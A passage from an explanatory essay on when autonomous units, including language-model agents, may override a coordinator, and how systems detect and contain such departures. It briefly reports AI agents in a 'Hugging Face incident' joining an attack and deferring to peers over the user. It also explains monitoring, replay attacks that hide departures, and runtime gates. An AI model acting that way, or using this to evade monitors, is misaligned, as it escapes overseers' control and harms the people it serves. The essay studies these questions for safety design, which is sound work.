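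Real units fall between these extremes. Savalia writes that data-centre companies copied their designs from one campus to the next, so that "correlated design produced correlated tripping". The buildings are also close together and experience the same voltage dips. In Spain, the plants had different owners and settings, but the same regulations shaped how they controlled reactive power, and they all faced the same rising voltage. They did not need to communicate for their actions to coincide.

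A shared rule can also protect a system. One such rule, droop control, is the reason a grid survives the loss of a large power station. On 22 July, a frequency of 60.092 hertz would have made a generator with a typical 5% droop setting reduce its output by about 3% of its capacity, leaving aside the deadband. Thousands of megawatts of generation can respond this way without an order, and each response reduces the correction needed from the others. Spain's fixed power factor rule was just as gradual and widely shared, but as output fell, it pushed the voltage further in the direction it was already moving.

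## When acting against the coordinator is justified

A unit that disobeys an order may save the system or damage it, and it usually has to act before anyone can know which. Its mandate determines whether it was authorised to disobey, but disobeying without authorisation can be justified. That depends on what the unit had reason to expect when it acted, so a decision that turned out well may still have been reckless. The decision may also be judged differently under the law.

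### One unit and one order

Suppose the coordinator orders battery 3 to shut down because its cable is overheating. The battery's own thermometer shows a normal temperature, so the order may be a mistake. If it is, ignoring it saves the islanders an hour of reduced supply. If the order is right, ignoring it burns out the cable and costs them nine hours. Call the gain *G*, the loss *L*, and the probability that the order is wrong *p*. Compared with obeying, the expected result of ignoring the order is:

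expected gain = *p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is positive only when:

*p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

With *G* = 1 and *L* = 9, the threshold is 0.9. If the order is 80% likely to be wrong, ignoring it loses the islanders an hour on average, so the battery should obey it even though it is probably wrong. With nine hours to gain and one to lose, the threshold falls to 0.1.

The order is evidence, so any estimate of *p* has to include it. Suppose the thermometer alone makes it 95% likely that the cable is cool, which is odds of 19 to 1, and the coordinator is ten times as likely to order a shutdown when the cable is hot as when it is cool, because it has readings from further along the line. The odds that the order is wrong then drop to 19 to 10, a probability of about 66%, which is well below the threshold. But if the unit has a hot bearing that the coordinator can't detect, an order to keep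 running is not evidence that the bearing is fine, since the coordinator would have sent the same order either way.

### Asking first

The unit can often ask the coordinator about an order before acting. Suppose asking uses up the equivalent of 0.2 hours, counting the delay and the coordinator's time, and always gets the right answer. Asking is then worth *p* × *G* − 0.2. In the cable example, asking is better than obeying without question when *p* is above 0.2, and better than ignoring the order unless *p* is above about 0.98, so across most of the range the battery should wait for an answer before deciding whether to obey.

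Delay can remove this advantage. Asking is never the best choice once the time lost by asking exceeds *G* × *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*), which is 0.9 hours here. That time also depends on how many other units are asking. Confirmation requests caused little delay in smaller outages, but they caused long delays in the San Francisco blackout, when many cars sent them at once.

The value of asking also depends on how often the coordinator answers correctly. At *p* = 0.5, asking is worth 0.3 hours if the coordinator is always right, 0.05 hours if it is wrong 5% of the time, and −0.2 hours if it is wrong 10% of the time. In the last case, the battery would do better to obey at once. Even a small error rate matters this much because mistaken permission to keep running leads to a loss of nine hours.

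### The off-switch game

A unit that asks before acting leaves the decision to someone else. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to show when a machine has a reason to do that.

A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is *U*. The robot aims only to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know *U*. It can bypass the human and act at once, which yields *U*; switch itself off, which yields zero; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

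Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance that the action is worth +2 and a 40% chance that it is worth −2. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows the true value and chooses correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible, even if the robot is highly confident in its plan.

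The argument for waiting weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the human judges correctly with probability *r*, waiting in the example is worth 2*r* − 0.8, which beats acting at once only when *r* is above 0.6, the robot's own confidence in the action. If the robot were 95% confident, waiting would be better only if the human were right more than 95% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

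In their own version, the human errs less often when more is at stake, and the robot's estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The robot's incentive to wait is then:

incentive = *σ*² × *s* − |*μ*| × *c*

Here *s* measures how strongly the human's decisions respond to the true value of the action, and *c* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decision carries information. The second is what it would expect to lose if interruptions came at random. A more uncertain robot has a stronger incentive to defer because it has more to gain from that information.

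Designers can also make a machine too uncertain. In a simulation where the robot received a noisy signal of the human's preference, it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real noise in that signal. A robot with too little uncertainty resists correction, and one with too much can't pick out a worthwhile action to propose. Excessive uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

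The model's assumptions limit how far it applies to shared physical systems. It assumes that waiting causes no loss and that switching off is always possible, with a fixed value of zero. In the example, waiting is worth 0.8 more than acting, so acting would be better if the delay caused a loss greater than 0.8. A robotaxi that waits in a junction does cause a loss, both to itself and to everyone behind it. The model also assumes that the robot's only aim is to benefit the human, so its argument for deference does not apply to a unit such as battery 4, whose software was protecting its owner's investment.

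### Learning what the orders are for

The off-switch game consists of a single decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a longer relationship, in which a machine receives many orders and can learn from them what the person wants. It then has less reason to defer.

In each round, a human who knows what she wants orders a robot to take one of several actions. She usually picks a good one but sometimes makes a mistake, and serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. The robot has the same goal but has to infer it. It uses her past orders to estimate how much she cares about each feature of an action, such as its cost or speed, and then takes the action that scores best on that estimate, whether or not she ordered it. For example, an operator might tell a battery every evening for a month to keep at least 30% of its charge, and then one evening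 type 3%. A battery that always obeyed would discharge almost completely, but one that had learned from the earlier orders would stop at 30%.

Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible learning robot does at least as well as an obedient one in every round, and that the two behave identically only if the human never errs. They measure the robot's "autonomy advantage", the extra value it produces compared with following every order. In simulations, this advantage grew as the robot learned, while its obedience fell until it followed only correct orders. With an erratic human, the advantage was larger in the long run, but the robot learned more slowly because her orders were less informative.

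These proofs assume that the robot's model includes everything the human cares about. Suppose the operator wants low cost, little wear and quiet nights near a school, but the battery's software only has terms for cost and wear. Every order to run the cooling fans slowly at night looks like a mistake to the software, which overrides it. More orders can't correct this, because the model has no term for noise. In the simulations, a robot with missing features disobeyed more than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still outperformed the one that always obeyed. Designers who are unsure what matters should therefore err on the side of including too many considerations.

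Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing a feature. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can account for each one separately. A common type of learning robot, which picks the preferences that best fit the orders, should nearly always find preferences that fit a single order. If it often can't, its model probably lacks a feature, and the robot should keep obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when the model was complete.

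"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should "err on the side of obedience" in the meantime. The case for obedience is stronger for a unit in a shared system than the paper's simplified model suggests. In that model, rounds are independent, so disobedience never changes the next situation, and no other units have planned around the order. In a group of five batteries, if one ignores its setpoint, the mismatch also imposes a loss on the other four.

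### Guide dogs

Guide dogs are a well-established example of justified disobedience. *See Spot Guide* (2024), a paper on adapting a four-legged robot to guide blind people, describes how trainers teach the dogs "intelligent disobedience", refusing a command when the dog has noticed something the handler has not, such as a speeding car or a sudden drop. The roboticists Reuth Mirsky and Peter Stone have taken up the same idea for machines.

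The dog's refusal meets the earlier conditions almost perfectly. Obeying a wrong command to go forward could kill the handler, while refusing a correct one causes a delay of a few seconds, so the threshold for refusing is very low. The dog also has better evidence about the road, has no time to explain, and does nothing irreversible by standing still. Its training includes these refusals, so they are authorised departures.

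Refusals can have other grounds, and not all of them fit the pattern. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) collects hypothetical cases. A nurse robot ignores a patient's request for water because another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. A robot taxi refuses to drive off-road for its own safety. An assistant robot refuses to fetch a beer because its owner is an alcoholic. The nurse robot resembles the guide dog, since the first patient may not know about the emergency. But the owner who wants the beer knows everything the robot knows. The robot disagrees with him about what is good for him, and Milli and colleagues' warning about incomplete models applies most directly to this kind of disagreement.

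*Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2022) describes a simple physical example, a handheld robot that researchers built to help a person lay red and black tiles in a pattern. The person carries the robot between the stacks and the board, and the robot places the tiles and tracks progress. If the person tries to add a black tile when the pattern needs no more, the robot refuses and gestures towards the correct action. This works because the pattern is fixed and the robot has complete information about it.

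*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models the situation as a mathematical game in which a human leader moves first and a machine follower responds. In its solution, intelligent disobedience is possible if a safe path to the goal exists, even when the human doesn't have the final say on whether to act. If no safe path exists, the follower still prevents harm. The model assumes that safe and harmful actions never change, but a guide dog on a real street has to cope with moving traffic. It also has only one follower, so it can't show what happens when several units each have permission to disobey.

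### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose the island has a switch that connects it to a neighbouring grid, and the software of any of the five batteries can close it. Closing it while the two grids are out of step would damage equipment. The coordinator has ordered that it stay open. Each battery's software is well designed, but it has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that closing the switch would be safe and useful. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one battery closes the switch is:

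1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 0.41

With twenty batteries, the chance is 0.88, even though each battery's estimate is as reliable as before. The most optimistic estimate determines the outcome for all of them, and a larger group is more likely to include one that is far too optimistic.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this effect and compared it with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. The curse arises in the paper's model even though every agent wants the common good and is as likely to underestimate an action's value as to overestimate it. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, and it took only one who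 thought they would do little harm.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one agent can spoil a result that requires all of them. On the aircraft carriers described earlier, any sailor can halt flight operations. If each of 100 sailors had a 1% chance of wrongly calling a halt during a landing period, the chance of at least one false halt would be 63%. The navy can tolerate false halts because each usually causes only a delay.

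The curse is much weaker when the system has spare capacity. A single battery can cause harm by closing the switch, but the island can survive the loss of any one battery's output. If each of the five batteries has an independent 10% chance of wrongly disconnecting, the chance that two or more do so is only about 8%. The curse is therefore most serious for actions where one unit can affect everyone, such as closing a switch, opening a valve or entering a single-track section of railway.

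### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for cases where any of several agents could act alone for the common good. Under it, each agent should reduce its likelihood of acting until the group would no longer act too often. Their paper describes three ways to do this.

Sharing information and discussing it before anyone acts can resolve a disagreement, but this takes time, and people often still disagree after hearing the same facts.

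Each agent can also correct its own estimate of the action's value. Its choice makes a difference only if nobody else acts, which would mean that all the others judged the action harmful. It should therefore ask how good the action is likely to be if its own estimate is the highest in the group. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before an agent acts, assuming that true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act whenever its estimate is above zero. With two agents, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1.

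Agents can also defer in action while keeping their own opinions. They can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote and respect the result, or, if they can't communicate, act only if they think a majority would approve. Even an arbitrary rule can work, such as letting the tallest person decide, because the decision no longer depends on who is the most optimistic. A coordinator has the same effect.

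### Would rational agents suffer from the curse?

One reply to Bostrom and colleagues is that the curse is a problem only for naive agents, because an agent that understands its situation will allow for it without a principle of conformity. Suppose each battery's estimate of whether closing the switch is good or bad is right 90% of the time, and both cases are equally likely in advance. If one battery's estimate is favourable and the other four are unfavourable, the chance that closing the switch is good is only 1 in 730, so a battery whose software worked this out would not close it.

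But if every battery reasoned this way, none would close the switch. Their inaction would then reveal nothing about their estimates, and a battery with a favourable estimate would again have good reason to act. In the stable solution, each battery acts on a favourable estimate with a probability of about one half.

The table compares this solution with other rules for the five batteries, using the same assumptions.

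| Rule | Harmful action goes ahead | Useful action doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Each battery follows its own estimate | 41% | 0.001% |
| Each battery allows for the curse and acts on a favourable estimate half the time | 23% | 5% |
| One designated battery decides | 10% | 10% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Foresight does prevent the worst result. With twenty batteries, it keeps the chance of a harmful action near 24% instead of letting it rise to 88%. Such foresight isn't unrealistic, since Hendricks and colleagues (2003) found that firms bidding in US federal auctions behaved largely as rational bidders would. But batteries that decide separately still make more errors than a designated battery or a vote, even with foresight. Foresight lowers their average error rate from 20% to 14%, compared with 10% for a designated battery and 0.9% for a vote.

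Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that when identical agents all follow the best strategy they can share without communicating, none of them can improve the outcome by changing its own behaviour alone. He adds that giving agents different roles could well do better, as it does in the table. Deciding in advance which unit may act removes the need to communicate before acting, so it suits systems that have no time for a vote.

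### Too little initiative

Another objection is that the world already discourages independent action too much. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that people conform by reflex, stay loyal to their group, and face punishment or lost funding if they dissent. Its examples of independent action include Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. On this view, a general principle of conformity would add to the existing bias and prevent more good than harm.

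Bostrom and colleagues largely accept the historical point, acknowledging that much progress came from people whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They also acknowledge that the principle seems to imply Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, since most people with access to them presumably opposed doing so. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may have done good only by offsetting excessive deference. Their earlier draft, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (2013), states more openly that if a strong bias towards conformity remains, removing the opposite bias alone could make matters worse.

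*Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) adds the economic argument that independent judgement is a form of insurance. A routine works until conditions change, and then someone has to recognise that it has failed. People need this ability only occasionally but have to maintain it all the time, and pressure to conform can discourage them from doing so. An operator that never lets units act on their own judgement has a similar problem, because it will have no record of how well they judge when it needs them to.

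*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) suggests that the curse needs less attention where institutions already expect individual errors and catch them later, as many do. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule, for example, should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to detect them. Rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies lack such protection and so require extra caution. By this test, a battery controller can act against the coordinator more readily when other equipment will catch its mistakes, and should be cautious when nothing can block its command before the switch operates.

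In the Hugging Face incident, the agents showed too much initiative in attacking and too little in refusing or warning anyone. A vote among them would probably have approved the attack, since most of them joined it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem when they ask whether a vote should include everyone the action affects, not just those able to carry it out. Conformity helps only if agents conform to the right group, and several of these agents deferred to their peers when they should have deferred to the user who had set the task's limits.

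### Copies of one model

The 41% figure depends on the agents making mistakes independently. Five batteries running the same language model on similar readings may not. If they always made the same judgment, the chance that at least one would wrongly close the switch would be 10%, the same as for a single battery, so they would be safer in this respect than independent agents.

They are also more dangerous because a majority vote no longer lowers the error rate, which stays at 10% instead of falling to 0.9%. One shared error can also disconnect all of them at once, as in the earlier example of 100 batteries running the same software.

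Real models are in between, and even different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying models from several companies therefore provides less independence than it appears to.

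The same study simulated a case structured like the unilateralist's curse. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter, so an applicant needed only one favourable judgement. If the judgements had been independent, about 99.7% of applicants (1 − 0.75²⁰) would have got at least one interview. In the simulation, about 80% did.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of its questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer. Agreement between models is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, though voting may still be useful, since the comparison is with the best model and not a typical one. Both studies used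 text questions, and models that control equipment might share fewer errors if their sensors gave them different readings.

Discussion can also destroy the independence of agents' judgments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes between false agreement that comes from a common model and false agreement that develops as agents adjust to one another's views. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that an error can gain support as agents repeat it, even if none was confident at first. Sharing information, the first remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggest, therefore works better if the agents record their own estimates before they see anyone else's.

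When units are identical, the designer should calculate the threshold using the loss *L* that would result if every unit in the same situation made the same choice. If one of five batteries disconnects to protect its cells, *L* is small because the other four can cover for it, but if all five disconnect, the result is a blackout.

### Weighing a departure

No single feature decides whether a departure is justified, but each of the arguments above identifies something that raises or lowers the threshold.

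| Feature of the situation | Effect on the case for departing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying would cause immediate, serious harm | Strengthens it | *G* is large, so a modest chance of error is enough |
| The unit can easily reverse its action | Strengthens it | *L* is small, as when a guide dog stands still |
| The unit has evidence that the coordinator lacks | Strengthens it | The coordinator would have sent the same order in either case |
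| There is no time to ask | Strengthens it, if obeying is the greater risk | Delay can cost more than the answer is worth |
| Coupling is weak or headroom is ample | Strengthens it | The other units can absorb a mistake |
| The coordinator has a wider view | Weakens it | The order is evidence that it is correct |
| The unit may not know everything the order is for | Weakens it | Sensible orders can look like errors |
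| Any one of many units could take the same irreversible step | Weakens it | The most optimistic unit decides for all |
| The units share a model | Weakens it | They may all depart together, and their agreement proves little |

Battery 3 would be justified in refusing the order it received at seven in the evening to charge at 20 kilowatts, even if the order was probably correct. Frequency was already 0.06 hertz low, which means the load was 115 kilowatts, since all five batteries were set to supply 20 kilowatts each. If battery 3 obeyed, the other four would have to supply 135 kilowatts but could deliver only 100, so relays would disconnect customers using 35 kilowatts. If the order was correct, perhaps because a 50-kilowatt generator was about to start, refusing would leave frequency about 0.14 hertz high for a short time and nobody would lose power. The battery could also begin charging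 later if the coordinator confirmed the order.

The overheating cable is a harder case because a later message can't restore a burnt-out cable, and the coordinator may have a reading from a part of the cable that the battery can't measure. The battery should therefore obey the shutdown order first and query it afterwards.

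## How a system detects and limits an agent that departs

A sub-agent can be wrong about whether its departure is justified, so the rest of the system needs protection that doesn't depend on the sub-agent's judgement. Pirani and colleagues describe three layers of defence against attacks: preventing them, detecting those that get through, and withstanding those that go undetected. When a sub-agent departs, for whatever reason, the rest of the system has to notice, stop relying on the values it sends, block its harmful actions and replace what it was supplying.

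### Comparing behaviour with a prediction

A coordinator can detect a departure by predicting what each unit should do and comparing the prediction with a measurement. Engineers call the difference the residual. On the island, the prediction comes from the droop rule. If battery 3 has a setpoint of 20 kilowatts and frequency is 0.04 hertz low, the battery should be producing 22 kilowatts. If its meter reads 18.5, the residual is −3.5 kilowatts.

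Even a healthy battery rarely has a residual of exactly zero, because meters are imprecise. The coordinator therefore raises an alarm only when the residual exceeds a threshold. Suppose the meters' random errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 kilowatts, and the coordinator reads all five batteries every four seconds.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms from five healthy batteries | Chance that one reading misses a 2 kW departure |
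|---|---|---|
| 1 kW | About 205 an hour | 2% |
| 1.5 kW | About 12 an hour | 16% |
| 2.5 kW | About one every 16 days | 84% |

Averaging several readings lets the system catch more departures with fewer false alarms. The average of 25 readings has a standard deviation of 0.1 kilowatts, so a threshold of 0.5 kilowatts catches a 2-kilowatt departure almost every time and gives a false alarm about once a year. But 25 readings take 100 seconds, and the other batteries need enough headroom to make up the difference in power until then.

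A small, persistent departure is harder to detect because meters can also have constant errors. If a meter may be off by a constant half a kilowatt, a steady reading of 19.5 kilowatts instead of 20 could mean either that the battery is delivering too little or that the meter is badly calibrated. Taking more readings doesn't help distinguish the two. Over 30 days, a half-kilowatt shortfall adds up to 360 kilowatt-hours. A prediction model that keeps updating can also hide a departure if the battery drifts slowly enough, because its predictions shift to match the new behaviour.

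Control rooms also check readings against one another. Their software calculates the grid state that best fits all the readings and treats a large remaining mismatch as a sign of bad data. This catches an error only if other readings conflict with it. If five batteries each report 20 kilowatts but a meter on the main cable reads 92, at least one reading is wrong. Without the cable meter, the software could not detect a false report from a battery in this way.

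*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) shows that this protection can be weak on a local grid with few sensors. In a simulation, typically only about 1% of an error in a solar unit's power reading appeared as a mismatch, because the estimate moved to fit the reading. When Xia deliberately corrupted the data, the overall mismatch score rose by a median of 0.9, but a rise of about 30 was needed to trigger an alarm.

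A compromised unit might also hide a departure by replaying its earlier, normal readings. Pirani and colleagues describe a defence called watermarking, in which the coordinator adds small random changes to its orders. A battery that receives orders for 20.3, 19.8 and 20.1 kilowatts should show the same pattern in its output, but a recording made earlier won't contain it. However, the random changes mean the system never runs exactly at its best setting.

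### Checking the messages between agents

An agent can also mislead the others through its messages. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) presents a way to check the messages in a chain of three agents on a simulated rural grid. A forecaster predicts demand and renewable output, an estimator works out the voltages, and a dispatcher, which may be a language model, decides how much to charge the batteries and how much renewable output to cut. Each agent treats the previous agent's numbers as if they were measurements, so an error can pass down the chain.

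GridAnchor checks these numbers against meter readings and the physics of the grid. For example, the forecaster's figures should add up to the power flowing through the substation, and the dispatcher's stated voltage should match the voltage its action would produce. A trained model scores each number for signs of error, and a statistical procedure sets the alarm threshold to give a false-alarm rate the operator chose in advance.

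If GridAnchor detects nothing suspicious, the dispatcher's action goes ahead. Otherwise, GridAnchor identifies the agent that made the original error, corrects the doubtful numbers and has the later agents redo their work. If the dispatcher's message still looks wrong, GridAnchor makes the smallest change to the action that should keep the grid within its limits.

In the worst unprotected case, an error of units or scale in the dispatcher's message raised the voltage to 6.7% above nominal, past the 5% limit. With GridAnchor, the voltage after the same step was 4.3% above nominal. No part of the grid left its voltage limits on the test days, but GridAnchor cut 8.9% more renewable output than a controller with perfect information.

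Simpler detectors did nearly as well when Bahi and Masrur combined them with the same corrective steps, so much of the benefit may come from the correction rather than the detection. GridAnchor also missed most outdated messages whose numbers were consistent with one another, and most forecast errors that affected a single location.

### Discounting one agent's value

When agents agree on a value by repeated averaging, they can limit a misbehaving agent's influence without identifying it. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, discuss a method called the Weighted Mean Subsequence Reduced algorithm, or W-MSR. The designer chooses a number *F*, the most misbehaving neighbours that a normal agent should be able to withstand. In the usual version, each normal agent repeats these steps every round:

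1. It collects its neighbours' values and compares them with its own.
2. Among the values above its own, it drops the *F* highest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
3. Among the values below its own, it drops the *F* lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own and adopts the result.

In Zhang and colleagues' slightly different version of the rule, an agent drops the *F* highest and *F* lowest values among its neighbours, whatever its own value is.

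Suppose four batteries start at 20 kilowatts and battery 5 stays at 0. Under plain averaging, the four would move towards 0. With *F* = 1, each of the four receives the values 20, 20, 20 and 0. None of these is higher than its own value, so it drops nothing in step 2. In step 3 it drops the 0. It then averages its own 20 with the three remaining 20s and stays at 20, in this round and every later one.

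If the four batteries start at 18, 19, 21 and 22 instead, they settle at 19.33, although their average is 20. W-MSR makes the normal agents agree on a value within the range of their starting values, but not necessarily on their average. Battery 5 could still influence the result by sending a value inside the range, such as 18.5, but it couldn't pull the others outside that range.

### How many links the filter needs

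W-MSR can fail even when every agent behaves correctly. In an example based on one from Zhang and colleagues, ten batteries form two groups of five. Each battery is linked to every other battery in its group and to one battery in the other group. One group starts at 10 kilowatts and the other at 20. With *F* = 1, every battery drops the only value it receives from the other group, so the groups never agree.

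A property called *r*-robustness rules out this kind of deadlock. A group of agents is *r*-reachable if at least one member has at least *r* neighbours outside the group. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two non-empty groups with no shared members, at least one is *r*-reachable. W-MSR brings the normal agents to agreement if the network is (2*F* + 1)-robust and no normal agent has more than *F* misbehaving neighbours. An agent can drop at most 2*F* values in a round, so an agent with 2*F* + 1 neighbours outside its group always keeps at least one outside value.

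With *F* = 1, the network has to be 3-robust, and five fully connected batteries meet this condition. In any two separate groups of these batteries, one group has at most two members, because two groups of three would need six batteries. Each member of that smaller group is linked to the other four batteries, at most one of which is in its own group, so it has at least three neighbours outside the group.

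Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, note that a fully connected network of *n* agents is *n*/2-robust, rounded up, which is the maximum for a network of that size. To withstand two misbehaving neighbours under the (2*F* + 1) condition, a network must be 5-robust, so it needs at least nine agents. The condition is this demanding because it covers agents that send different values to different neighbours. If misbehaving agents can only broadcast the same value to all neighbours, five fully connected agents can withstand two of them.

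These links use energy and communication capacity. Lee and Panagou's results imply that five batteries need at least nine of their ten possible links to stay 3-robust. Checking whether a large network is robust is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete, which means no known method solves it quickly in every case.

### When the odd one out is right

The filter only compares each value with the others, so it also discards a correct value that differs from the rest. Suppose all five batteries should stop because a section of cable is overheating, but only battery 5 has a sensor near it and sends 0. The other four drop its value and stay at 20 kilowatts. If battery 5 follows the same rule, it drops one of the 20s it receives and averages the other three with its own 0. It moves to 15 kilowatts, then 18.75, and eventually 20, so its warning is lost after a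 few rounds. A designer can avoid this by sending safety warnings on a separate channel, where they prompt an inspection instead of entering the average.

Ballotta, Como and colleagues (2022), in *Can Competition Outperform Collaboration?*, propose a rule that doesn't discard any values. Each agent holds partly to its own starting value:

new value = λ × own starting value + (1 − λ) × average of the neighbours' values

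At λ = 0, the agent relies entirely on its neighbours, and at λ = 1 it ignores them. Between these values, a misbehaving neighbour has only a limited effect on the agent. If battery 5 is broken and stays at 0, the other four settle at 10 kilowatts with λ = 0.2 and at about 6 with λ = 0.1. Both results are better than falling to 0 but much worse than the 20 kilowatts reached with W-MSR.

The rule does preserve some of the influence of an agent that is right. If battery 5 starts at 0 because of the hot cable and every battery uses λ = 0.2, battery 5 settles at 13.3 and the others at 16.7. But the agents also fail to agree fully when they all cooperate. Five healthy batteries that start at 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 would settle between 19.67 and 20.33.

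The approach is more useful in networks with few links, where W-MSR has no guarantee. Ballotta and colleagues simulated sparse networks of 100 agents and found that their rule came closer than W-MSR to the normal agents' true average. The best λ was often between 0.1 and 0.2. Their rule also doesn't require the designer to guess *F*. If *F* is too low, misbehaving agents get past W-MSR's filter, and if it is too high, the normal agents may discard so much that they never agree.

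The setup of these simulations somewhat favours the new rule. The misbehaving agents sent roughly constant values with random noise, which is easier to withstand than a clever attack, and the researchers chose λ using an assumption about how far off those values would be.

### Blocking an action before it reaches the equipment

Discounting battery 5's messages doesn't stop it from charging at the wrong time. To prevent that, the system needs a runtime gate, a check outside the agent that approves or blocks each action before it reaches the equipment. The agent must have no other way to control the equipment, or it could bypass the gate.

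*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a gate for language-model agents that operate a power grid. The agent must choose from a short list of commands, such as changing a generator's output, opening a line or disconnecting some of the load. The gate checks that the command is complete and its numbers are in range. It then simulates the command on a model of the grid's current state to calculate the resulting power flows. It releases the command only if the grid would stay connected, every line and generator would stay within its limits, and the disconnected load would not exceed a set amount. Otherwise it withholds the command and sends the reasons to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

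A gate like this could have blocked the order for battery 3 to charge when frequency was already low, because it would have predicted the shortage. The prediction is the same whether the order came from a mistake, an intruder or a language model's judgement.

In Rafy's main test, a random generator stood in for a compromised language model and produced 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials. A check of the commands' format let through all 421, a filter for suspicious wording let through 210, and TwinGridShield let through none. Rafy cautions that this result shows only that TwinGridShield follows its own rules, because the grid model it uses to check commands also determined which ones counted as unsafe.

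A second test is more informative because the gate's data were wrong. When actual loads differed from the gate's figures by up to 20%, it accepted 5.63% of the unsafe commands. When the lines' true ratings were 20% below those in the model, it accepted 30.09%, and with a 5% error in the ratings it accepted 10.24%. The gate didn't block any safe commands in these tests, so an operator could add a safety margin, though the gate would then block some safe commands.

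A gate that checks only the final command misses errors in earlier messages, but those errors may rarely lead to unsafe actions. Bahi and Masrur planted errors in their forecaster or estimator in 257 episodes, and only three led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions came from the dispatcher's own mistakes.

Blocking a command is dangerous if the equipment needs a new one. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, supplies a replacement command. A complex controller runs the equipment in normal conditions. Engineers have verified that a second, simpler controller keeps the system safe from any state within a certain region, and a monitor switches control to it before the system leaves that region.

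For example, a language model might drive a warehouse robot at 2 metres a second. The simple controller can only brake, at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to hand control to the simple controller when an obstacle is 2.2 metres away. The engineers have to know the brakes and the distance, but not how the language model drives. Xia points out that Simplex assumes the monitor observes the true state of the system.

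### When the gate and the agent share bad data

Battery 1's faulty charge gauge made the battery look almost empty, so the software decided to cut output. A gate that read the same gauge would have allowed the cut, so it would have added no assurance against that error.

Xia studied this problem on a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. An agent asked to raise the output of a few of them, and a gate had to determine whether the voltage would stay within 5% of its nominal value. Xia deliberately placed all 1,654 cases near the limit. The ordinary gate combined a model of the grid with a test for bad data. Xia's alternative also used readings from a separate source, up to four customer meters.

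The alternative gate checks the safety of the action directly. It adds the expected voltage rise to the reading from each of these meters and blocks the action if any total is over the limit. Otherwise, it carries out a quarter or half of the action and checks that the voltage changes as predicted.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, with corrupted data | Safe requests refused, with correct data |
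|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 3% |
| Ordinary gate with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Ordinary gate with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Gate with independent readings and a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

A wider margin provided much less protection than independent readings and made the gate refuse far more safe requests. The 22% refusal rate would probably be lower in normal operation, since every safe request in the study was within 1% of the limit. Even a lower rate would matter to a solar company if the gate kept cutting its output unnecessarily.

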